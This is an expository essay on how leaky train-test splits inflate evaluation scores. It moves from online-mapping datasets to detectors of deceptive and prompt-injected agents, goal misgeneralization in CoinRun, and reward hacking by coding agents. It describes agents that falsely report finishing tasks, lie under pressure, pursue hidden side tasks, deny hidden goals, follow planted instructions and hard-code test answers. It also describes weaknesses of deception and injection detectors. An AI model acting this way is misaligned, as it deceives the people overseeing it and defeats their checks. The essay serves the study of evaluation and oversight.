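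Research on self-driving cars provides an earlier and larger example. In online mapping, a model uses a car's sensors to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined the two standard datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Both had been split by time, mainly for research on moving objects, and the cars often drove the same streets again. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 85% of test samples were within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%. A model could therefore score well by recognizing a street from training and reproducing its map.

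Lilja and colleagues made new splits with almost no such overlap and retrained the models. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a predicted line as correct if it lies close enough to the real one. MapTRv2, a leading model, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Across models, accuracy fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2.

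Differences in difficulty and training data may also contribute to these drops, but two other findings point to memorization. In one example, a model trained on the original split drew a side road that was hidden from every camera, but didn't draw it when trained on the new split. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives, which showed the same streets. This raised accuracy by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one. Extra views of known streets evidently help a model recall those streets but do little to help it map others.

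The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so a researcher who only wanted to know which was best would rarely have been misled. Conclusions about design were less stable. Training the model to also estimate depth had added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split but gave no significant gain on the new one.

When Lilja and colleagues trained and tested in different cities, MapTRv2's accuracy fell further, to 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. The previous split had already removed nearly all the overlap, so this additional drop mostly reflects differences between cities.

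Several later projects have adopted geographic splits. *PseudoMapTrainer* (2025) and *SDTagNet* (2025) use those of Lilja and colleagues, and *D2HDMap* (2026) uses another that came with the model StreamMapNet. *MapLightning* (2026) puts its mapping results on the original split in an appendix, but keeps that split for detecting objects such as cars, because overlap matters less when the objects move between visits. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a new dataset built with separate training, validation and test areas, and its test maps are not public.

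However, *Polymap* (2025) noted that most methods still used the old split, and *ReSMap* (2026) reports results on it for comparison with earlier work.

### Error against distance from the training data

Researchers can often check for leakage without retraining by scoring one model separately on test items near to and far from its training data. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a mapping system that combines camera images with aerial photographs. Overlap matters especially for this system because, when a street is in both the training and test splits, the system receives the same aerial photograph of it both times.

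On the original nuScenes split, the system scored 87.2 mAP on the 5,295 samples inside the area covered by training and 54.0 on the 283 samples outside it. When Lengerer and colleagues trained and tested the system on geographically separate data, it scored 54.7. The match between the last two scores suggests that the lower score on the separate split is mainly due to the missing overlap, not to unusually hard streets. But the scores matched only when the system mapped an area of 60 by 30 m. For 100 by 50 m, it scored 39.3 outside the training area and 53.0 on the separate split. Only 202 samples lay outside the training area at this larger size, so the streets in them may not have been typical.

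Distance alone can't separate leakage from difficulty, because places far from the training data also tend to have unfamiliar road layouts. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) measured, for each validation sample in nuScenes, the distance to the nearest training sample and the difference between its road layout and the most similar one in training. The two measures correlated at 0.72. MapTRv2's error correlated at 0.57 with the layout difference, but only 0.38 with distance.

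To isolate the effect of location, they compared samples within 5 m of the training data with samples farther away, selecting both groups to have equally unfamiliar layouts. For MapTRv2, the median error in the shape of the predicted lines was 25% higher in the distant group on nuScenes and 7% higher on Argoverse 2. For another model, MapQR, it was 57% and 14% higher.

By comparison, MapTRv2's median error more than doubled when Hubbertz and colleagues replaced the original nuScenes split with Lilja and colleagues' split. This suggests that memorized locations account for only part of the drop in accuracy. Matching the layouts may understate that part, though. A street's layout is familiar to the model because the street was in the training data, so matching layouts also removes some of the advantage of having trained on that location.

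Scores can also differ because the training data differs. MapTRv2 scored 25.0 mAP on Lilja and colleagues' nuScenes split and 28.5 on StreamMapNet's, although fewer than 1% of validation samples in either were within 5 m of the training data. StreamMapNet's split has a more varied training set, which Hubbertz and colleagues believe explains the difference.

### Scores that a lookup table can reach

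A lookup baseline shows how much of a score a predictor can get just by recalling its training data. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) used one to study models that predict the next place a person will visit. The baseline counts how often people in the training data went from one place to another, and predicts the most common next places. On records from New York, the right answer was among its top five predictions 24.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the best of five neural networks.

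They also sorted the test trajectories by how many places they shared with the most similar training trajectory. When the overlap was above 80%, the baseline was right 88.9% of the time and the best network 87.5%. When it was below 20%, the baseline was right 4.5% of the time and the best network 7.6%. A trip to an unfamiliar place is hard for anyone to predict, so the drop doesn't prove that the network memorized. But the small gap between network and baseline shows that a good overall score on this test requires little more than recall. On taxi trips in Porto, however, the best network was right 45.3% of the time and the baseline 30.9%, so the network had learned something there that the counts don't contain.

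In robotics, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces movements by gradually removing noise, on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. They also built a lookup table that finds the most similar training observation and replays the movement that followed it. Both succeeded every time when the cup was in a position used in training. When the researchers put the cup between those positions, the diffusion policy closely reproduced one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them. It also produced a movement from training when they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The experiment covered one task and a small dataset, and He and colleagues expect that policies trained on much more data may generalize.

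When a lookup baseline matches a model's score, the test can't distinguish understanding from recall. This doesn't prove that the model works by lookup, because two predictors can reach the same score in different ways. The comparison is especially useful for datasets such as AgentDrift, whose splits share task templates. If the baseline still scores well under a blocked split, related items remain on both sides.

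## What the choice of split does to detectors of deceptive and hijacked agents

Training a detector requires many examples of the behaviour it should catch, and most agents seldom produce them. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. An automated judge found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, but in only 7 of GPT-6 Astra's 405 runs and none of Claude Opus 5's 472. Of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could classify, 343 contained an outright false claim, 69 left out something important, and two used evasive wording.

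Researchers therefore generate examples in bulk. For the two rarer kinds of deception, Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 scenario templates and had Gemini 3.8 Flash turn them into deceptive and honest dialogues. By the formula for clustered samples, the effective sample size can't exceed 12 divided by the intraclass correlation, however many dialogues the model writes. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on these dialogues together with real trajectories. The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on a test set with 37 real positives. Counting all three kinds of deception raised the number of positives only to 39, so at most two lacked a false claim. The test therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the generated dialogues help to detect the rarer kinds.

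Bulk generation is especially risky when researchers produce the deceptive and honest examples in separate batches. Any difference between the batches, such as in names or topics, then predicts the label. A random split puts examples from both batches in both the training and test sets, so a detector that has learned the difference will score well.

### The simulated worlds in AgentDrift

The clearest example is *AgentDrift*, whose 12,536 trajectories all come from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. An attack succeeds in 5,536 of them, meaning the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. The rest are 4,000 ordinary trajectories, 1,500 in which the agent resists an attack, and 1,500 in which harmless content looks suspicious. Each trajectory is set in a simulated world consisting of a user's name, email address and employer, a date, and three or four contacts.

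A random split assigned 70% of the trajectories to training and 15% each to validation and test, with the same proportions of each category and domain in all three sets. As a result, 1,868 of the 1,881 test trajectories take place in a world that also occurs in training. To measure the effect, *AgentDrift* uses a lookup baseline that finds the same world in the training set and predicts its most common category, or "benign" if the world is new. Without using any information about what the agent did, this baseline tells successful attacks from everything else with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no successful attack". A simple classifier that uses six features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of messages to outside addresses, is right about 73% of the time, according to its published counts.

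| Domain | Distinct worlds | Accuracy of the lookup baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 47 | 47.7% |
| Banking | 287 | 96.9% |
| Web | 271 | 93.3% |
| Coding | 271 | 96.2% |
| Medical | 293 | 98.2% |

Email differs because of an accident of scheduling. In each domain, six jobs ran in parallel, each producing one type of trajectory. The first job to start was meant to create a pool of 50 worlds and save it for the others. In four domains, several jobs started before a saved pool existed and created their own, so most worlds had only one type of trajectory. In email, the pool already existed when the jobs started, and all six used it. Every email world therefore occurs in every category, so recognizing the world doesn't help predict the category. The lookup baseline does worse there than a constant answer. Successful attacks are the largest of the four categories in email, at 46% of trajectories,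 so the baseline probably predicts an attack for most worlds and is wrong more than half the time.

The same dataset shows that overlap alone does little harm. Its task templates also appear in both train and test, but 248 of the 250 occur in all four categories, so a detector can infer little about the label from the template. World identity matters in four domains because it predicts the label there.

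*AgentDrift* proposes that researchers either anonymize the worlds or hold some out, and that they state which they did. Anonymizing replaces names, companies and addresses with placeholders that still show who is a contact and which addresses lie outside the user's organization. Holding out worlds means that no test world appears in training. Anonymizing removes the cue from training, so the detector has to learn something else. Holding out worlds leaves the cue in training, so a detector may rely on it and fail the test, even though it could have learned to recognize attacks from better data. *AgentDrift* doesn't report how any detector scores under either remedy.

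Neither remedy removes patterns found throughout the collection. For example, 29% of the planted instructions name the same fictitious internet domain, and the planted text almost always appears at the second or third step. Evaluators can mask the repeated names, but they would need new trajectories to vary the position. They would need trajectories from another model to test whether a detector has learned Llama's style of writing attacks.

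### Keeping all runs of a task together

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a stricter split for a detector of false completion reports, in which an agent says it did a task that it hadn't done. The detector is a probe that reads the agent's internal activations at the first step, the last few steps and the final report. They ran each task under three prompts, one telling the agent not to give up, one neutral and one asking for honesty, and put all runs of a task in the same part of the split. The probe's average AUROC was 0.923 for Qwen3-14B, 0.909 for Qwen3-8B and 0.934 for Gemma 3 12B. When they held out one of the prompts instead, AUROC was between 0.896 and 0.928.

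Under this split, the probe can still recognize the type of task, though not a particular task. Of the dataset's nine types, 1 to 5 are impossible, for instance because a file is missing or a tool is broken, and 6 to 9 are possible. All 940 false reports come from the impossible types, along with 839 honest reports of failure. The other 1,431 honest reports come from the possible types. A lookup baseline given only whether a task was possible would rank every false report above 63% of the honest ones and tie with the other 37%, for an AUROC of 0.63 + 0.37/2, or about 0.82. Given the exact type and how often each type led to a false report, it would score between 0.87 and 0.89, depending on the model.

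Much of the probe's score could therefore come from recognizing the type of task. The impossible tasks come from an earlier benchmark, while GPT-5.5 wrote the possible ones, so the probe could also predict the label from wording. Removing the first step's activations, which encode the original request, lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. This drop is consistent with a shortcut based on the task, but detecting false reports also legitimately requires information about what the agent was supposed to do. Scoring the probe on the impossible tasks alone would show how well it separates false reports from honest admissions of failure.

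Xu and colleagues also held out whole families of tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the probe still scored 0.902 on reading PDF files without training on any such tasks. On web research it scored 0.498, no better than guessing, but this rose to 0.842 after they added four labelled web examples of each outcome under each prompt. A developer who knows what kinds of task an agent will do could therefore fix much of the problem with a few labelled examples. However, the main score of 0.909 does not show that the detector can be useless on a new kind of task.

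### Holding out the source of the data

Developers also train detectors of planted instructions on text alone, usually by combining public datasets. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps every paraphrase and disguised copy of an example in the same part of its split. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their company's detector. Their headline result comes from a random split, though they also check the detector using folds that keep near-identical prompts together. On the random split, the detector's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 98.6%. But about 73% of the samples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score 84.4%.

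Grouping near-copies still leaves differently worded prompts from the same dataset on both sides of the split. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of this overlap by training linear probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can often label a prompt correctly by recognizing its dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time gave 0.912, and across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The official test sets did not reveal this drop, giving an AUROC of 0.997, because they come from the same sources as the training data.

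Fomin still found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels, so datasets with only one label don't explain the whole drop. But holding out a dataset can also remove an entire kind of attack from training, which makes the test harder. The pooled score may also exaggerate the gap, because Fomin uses a separate probe for each held-out dataset and ranks all their scores together. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each ranks its own prompts well.

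*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines a more direct kind of overlap by comparing a released detector's published training data with a benchmark cited in the detector's favour. It also reports that developers of newer detectors often publish results on test sets they made themselves or adapted from a well-known benchmark.

A brief search found no study that tests the same detector under a random split, with scenarios held out, and with generating models held out. Fomin's comparison of random folds with held-out datasets comes closest. Outside safety, Balcells and colleagues compared three splits for their sequence probes and got similar results on average. For one model and one generator, though, R² was 0.88 when testing on random positions, 0.64 on a contiguous stretch and 0.74 on other sequences. A random split can therefore mislead in a particular setting even when the average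 difference is small, so a small gap between splits for one safety detector is little evidence that the gap will be small for another.

### One probe for many kinds of deception

Researchers usually train deception probes on simple material and test them on richer scenarios, which avoids most direct overlap. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements twice, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive. A linear probe learned to use the model's activations to distinguish the two cases. The probe could not rely on whether a statement was true, because the researchers left out the activations for the last few words.

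With the standard pair of prompts, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. Separate probes, each trained on 80% of one dataset and tested on the other 20%, scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A developer with only one dataset could easily conclude from such a score that deception detection was solved. Leakage could explain the gap, but so could the fact that the separate probes trained on the same kind of deception they were tested on. Either way, their scores give no evidence of how well they would detect deception in other settings.

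The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has explicit instructions to lie. The game comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of deceptive and honest responses in six scenarios that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. On a set of known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer that hurt the company, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for.

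They then tried other prompt pairs, including pairs for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The single best probe, chosen with samples from three of the ten datasets, raised the average by only 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the test results. They also split each dataset in half, chose a probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. In synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. Matching the probe to the type of deception seems to help, but a developer has to know beforehand which type to expect.

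Even separate deception datasets may share a resemblance to tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied a probe that distinguishes tests from real use and found that most deception datasets looked like tests, while ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset did not. If a developer took deceptive examples from such datasets and honest ones from ordinary chats, a detector could learn to recognize tests instead of deception, and holding out one deception dataset wouldn't reveal the problem. Taking honest and deceptive examples from the same scenarios reduces this risk.

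### Transfer to long agent trajectories

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to make a probe general by training it on far more data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from short conversations to records of agents using tools. In each deceptive transcript, the model contradicts something established earlier in the text. To remove several shortcuts, they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts and controlled for length and number of messages. In families with lies that a model produced itself, they added transcripts that the model hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a cue.

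The two benchmarks used to test the probes instruct some agents to pursue a hidden side task during ordinary work. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. Most of the training transcripts came from models other than the ones under test, so the probes had to generalize to text from a different model as well as to longer trajectories. Each probe was still trained on the activations of the model it would monitor, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on one model's activations would work on another's.

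Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes for three large models on between 3,000 and about 153,000 transcripts. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the largest size. Every training set included all 28 families in equal numbers, apart from the full set, so this experiment shows the benefit of more transcripts, not of more varied ones. Testing variety would require changing the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed.

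For Kimi K3, one of the largest models, two probe designs that combine information from many words and layers scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, while simple linear probes scored 0.89. Under the random split of ship tracks, extra capacity mostly helped models memorize. Here the test scenarios come from a separate benchmark, so memorized training transcripts would help little, and the higher scores are better evidence of generalization.

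The scores are less certain than the number of episodes suggests, because the 700 SHADE-Arena episodes cover only 14 scenarios. The confidence intervals were calculated by resampling episodes, which treats the scenarios as fixed, so intervals for new scenarios would probably be wider. The researchers also adjusted the method to the benchmark. To score a step, they add a question about whether the agent did anything wrong and measure how the probe responds to a "yes" and a "no". They used a more specific question on BashArena because general ones caused false alarms in its long episodes. On SHADE-Arena, the choice of question changed AUROC by at most 0.06 for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

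All the misbehaving agents also share an instruction to misbehave, which a probe might detect in their activations. The scoring partly guards against this, because steps before an agent begins its side task count as negatives even though it already has the instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes without such instructions, on eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for five models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three. Further tests suggested that the model with the lowest score might not believe it had the goal. Its score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

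## Split designs for testing alignment out of distribution

Alignment tests check whether a system still behaves as its developers intend. They are hard to design because the cases that matter most are often out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. *MCAIR* held out tasks, Fomin held out datasets, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on scenarios from separate benchmarks. Each choice supports a different claim about a detector, so an evaluator has to decide which claim to test before choosing the split.

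### Eight steps from claim to score

The table sets out a procedure and says where each step comes from. Proposals are steps that still need a test on agents.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | States the claim and its target population | Survey sampling and ecology |
| 2. Inventory | Lists what items share: trajectory, task, environment, template, generator, model family, date, conventions | Proposal, combining factors from separate agent studies |
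| 3. Dependence | Estimates the variance at each level and runs a lookup baseline for each factor | Variance from ecology, baseline tested on agent data |
| 4. Blocks | Holds out whole units at the level of the claim | Ecology, tested on agents |
| 5. Buffer | Removes close relatives of the test blocks from training | Ecology, with a counterpart tested on agents |
| 6. Selection | Chooses settings and checkpoints using training blocks only | Tested on agents |
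| 7. Ladder | Reports scores from a random split to a fully held-out one | Ecology and genetics, partly tested on agents |
| 8. Uncertainty | Calculates intervals over blocks instead of episodes | Survey sampling, tested on agents |

A claim should name the system, the behaviour and the population. "The probe detects deception" is too vague to test. An evaluator can test the claim "the probe detects false completion reports in office applications absent from its training data" by holding out applications.

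If a factor in the inventory has only one value in the whole dataset, the evaluator has to collect data with another value or narrow the claim. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on every topic came from the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned that template.

An evaluator can measure dependence by fitting a mixed model without predictors, as Roberts and colleagues advise. The evaluator can then use a lookup baseline to check whether a factor predicts the label. If the environment's identity alone predicts it, the evaluator should balance the labels within each environment or hold out whole environments, and preferably do both. The estimated correlation is noisy when there are few environments, so a low estimate is then a poor reason to go back to a random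 split.

A buffer for agents can be based on shared parts instead of kilometres. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict from the first part of an agent's run whether it will succeed, so that an evaluator can stop the run early and save money. They collected more than 21,000 trajectories on three benchmarks, with 16 to 37 agents on each. To test the predictor on one agent, they train it only on the others, and a stricter version also removes from training any agent that shares the tested agent's model or harness. On two of the benchmarks, the predictor was right 89% to 97% of the time under strict controls. The tasks are the same in training and test, which suits a predictor that users will apply to new agents on a known benchmark, but the split would be wrong for a claim about new tasks.

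### Keeping selection away from the test blocks

Choosing between versions of a system by their scores on held-out blocks also leaks information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show how much this can matter. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations from role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

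Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to a few of the 100 main directions of variation in the activations. They still fitted its weights on the role-playing data, but used labels from each target dataset to choose the directions. This raised the two lower scores by 0.22 and 0.23. They call the result an upper bound, because a developer facing an unknown kind of deception has no such labels. They also had a language model choose the directions from descriptions of the training examples, which a developer could do without access to the target dataset. This raised the scores from 0.706 to 0.881 and from 0.606 to 0.662.

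In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer. The training scenarios were generated from ten families of vulnerability. The validation scenarios came from the same families but had different passwords, file names and programs. In one family, training used 24 programs and validation used three others. The researchers chose the reward, data format and checkpoint using only generated scenarios, and ran a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios only at the end. They also excluded one of the benchmark's families, escape through the container software Docker, from both training and validation.

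The final model succeeded in 93.3% of 120 runs, ten for each scenario. All eight failures were on the Docker scenario, so the model succeeded in 20% of runs on the withheld family and 100% elsewhere. An evaluator should report each level of novelty separately because the average hides this difference. One withheld family can't show how the model would do on others, though. The benchmark also has a scenario with no direct counterpart in training, in which the user has administrator rights without a password, and the model solved it every time.

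### Which goal did the agent learn?

CoinRun is the standard example of a test that needed a new kind of environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, as in the version by Cobbe and colleagues. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the idea.

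Held-out levels could not have revealed the problem, because the coin was at the end of those too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an environment doesn't distinguish between two goals, training in it may produce an agent with the unintended one. The evaluator therefore has to break the correlation between the coin and the end of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. They call the unintended goal a proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and it is distinguishing if some such policy does worse on the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the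 other levels and at most 1 on these, so

average loss in training ≤ α.

If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. If a share β of the levels in use is distinguishing, and the agent loses more than C on each by pursuing the proxy, its average loss in use is more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, an agent can be within 0.01 of optimal in training and lose more than 0.5 in use. Testing on a random sample of the training distribution would also show a loss of at most about 0.01, so it is nearly useless for telling the two goals apart.

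Mixing distinguishing levels into training can prevent the failure, but the share needed varies. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents also learned to find coins anywhere when the coin was spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three small maze games. Standard training failed until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two games and 1% in the third. Training that favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In one game, though, a version that estimated this shortfall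 poorly did worse than standard training.

### A test for the coin and its rivals

The number of coins collected is a misleading measure, because an agent running right will hit some of them by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right got 55.50%. The agent therefore closed only 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and Armstrong and colleagues think this gain comes from avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

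Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline: how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. This keeps the agent's skill at surviving and removes only its knowledge of where the coin is. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

An agent might seek any of several features at the end of a level, and moving the coin doesn't show which one. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so probing it would have suggested the wrong goal.

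A full test could combine these controls by running the agent on new levels in four versions:

1. with the coin at the end, to measure ability;
2. with the coin elsewhere and everything else the same;
3. with the coin elsewhere but invisible to the agent, to count accidental hits;
4. with the end wall removed or moved, to separate the remaining explanations.

Researchers have tested each of these controls on agents, but combining them on the same levels is a proposal. Since only one feature changes at a time, differences in difficulty between levels largely cancel out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly tested agents on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting points but with the cheese in different places. The evaluator should also record where the agent goes, because an agent that gets lost can earn the same low reward as one that runs straight past the coin.

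If a developer adds moved coins to the training data, moved coins no longer test an unfamiliar situation. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, which is proprietary to their company, collected 71.70% of the coins. Before the test, it had explored 50 levels with moved coins, prompted a person to choose between two possible goals, and trained further on such levels using its own estimate of the reward. It received no actual rewards there, so it is an advance for developers who can collect unlabelled data from the new setting. But unlike the standard agent's 59.13%, its score doesn't measure how an agent performs when it first encounters the new setting.

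Moving the coin tests one pair of goals, and agents may have other preferences that didn't show during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, some on one goal and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't assume which feature an agent will follow.

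Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features missing from the second goal. The inventory for an alignment test should therefore include earlier stages of training. Language-model agents can have unexpected preferences too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but objects that looked like goals influenced its behaviour even when they had no use. The paper suggests that the agent may have associated keys with progress in games.

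CoinRun levels come from independent seeds, so an evaluator can count each one as a separate observation. With 50,000 levels, the standard error on Armstrong and colleagues' 59.13% is only 0.2 percentage points. But that standard error applies to one trained agent. A claim about a training method requires several training runs, because the runs are then the independent units.

### A deception probe tested on new environments and new models

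A deception probe can fail because the environment is new, because the model is new, or because of the combination. Plant breeders face a similar problem when they predict how a maize variety will do in a field. DeSalvio, Adak and colleagues (2024), in *Near‐infrared reflectance spectroscopy phenomic prediction can perform similarly to genomic prediction*, test predictions on all four combinations of known or new varieties and known or new environments. In another set of maize trials, *Utility of Climatic Information via Combining Ability Models to Improve Genomic Prediction* found that predictions were best when both the variety and the environment were known and worst when both were new.

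Biologists use the same division for other paired data. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte, which sorts test pairs by whether both members, only the first, only the second or neither occurred in training. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* reports separate scores for random splits, pairs with one new drug and pairs with two new drugs. This division also helps in interpreting Brown and Young's finding that a simple ranking of objects predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. They held out pairs at random, so nearly all the objects in them had also appeared in other pairs. The result is good evidence that the agents' preferences are consistent, but it doesn't show that the ranking can predict choices between new objects.

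The following proposed design applies this scheme to a deception probe. An evaluator collects 40 trajectories from each of three models in each of 12 environments, or 1,440 in all. The probe trains on 480 of these, 30 from each pairing of two of the models with eight of the environments. The rest form four test sets. The last column assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.2 between trajectories from the same environment.

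| Test set | Environments | Models | Trajectories | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 8 | 2 | 160 | 160 |
| New model | 8 | 1 | 320 | 320 |
| New environments | 4 | 2 | 320 | about 19 |
| Both new | 4 | 1 | 160 | about 18 |

The first two test sets support claims about the same eight environments. Those environments are the whole population for such claims, so clustering by environment doesn't reduce the effective sample size. The last two test sets support claims about new environments in general, so clustering does reduce it. With 40 trajectories from each of four environments and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, and the effective sample size is 160/8.8, or about 18. Using two models in the new environments doubles the number of trajectories but raises the effective sample size only to about 19.

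If the probe is right 80% of the time on the last set, the usual standard error is 3.2 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 9.4. With only four environments, the 95% interval should also extend more than the usual two standard errors on each side. The *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 3.18, so the interval is about ±30 points. For AUROC, which is not a simple average, the evaluator could resample environments, but four environments allow only 35 distinct resamples.

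The evaluator can get more out of the same data by dividing the 12 environments into three groups of four and holding out each group with each model in turn. This takes nine training runs, which need little compute for a linear probe. Every trajectory is then in the "both new" set exactly once, and the effective sample size rises to about 58. The result describes the training method more than any single probe, and the interval is still approximate because the nine probes share much of their training data. The evaluator should calculate AUROC within each run before averaging, which avoids the problem with Fomin's pooled scores. If environments are easy to build, a better plan is to collect ten trajectories per model in each of 48 environments. Holding out 16 environments and one model would again leave 160 trajectories with both new, but with an effective sample size of about 57 in a single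 run.

Several details decide whether the four scores mean anything:

- **Activations.** Different models have different internal activations, so a probe trained on one can't simply read another. One fixed model should therefore read all the transcripts and supply the activations. The results then apply to monitoring transcripts from other models, not to reading a model's own activations as it acts.
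- **Labels.** Each combination should contain equal numbers of honest and deceptive trajectories. A lookup baseline that knows the environment and the model then does no better than chance.
- **Relatives.** Environments from one template belong in the same block, and so do models fine-tuned from the same base. If the 12 environments come from five templates, there are five blocks.
- **Selection.** The evaluator chooses the layer and other settings by holding out each of the eight training environments in turn.

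All four tests use the same trained probe, so differences in training data can't explain the differences between scores. They could in the maize schemes in *Utility of Climatic Information*, where testing new varieties removed about 20% of the data from training and testing new environments removed about 3%. In the four probe tests, the new environments may still be harder than the old ones, but the evaluator can check this with the swapped-training test from the ship study. Three models are also too few to show much about new models in general.

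### Reward hacking by coding agents

Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its measured score without achieving the objective the score is meant to measure. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Suppose a developer has trained an agent not to reward hack and wants to claim that it will seldom do so in new repositories, with new kinds of grader, and on tasks written after its training. A grader is whatever gives the agent its score, such as visible tests, hidden tests, a speed measurement or a language model that reviews the code.

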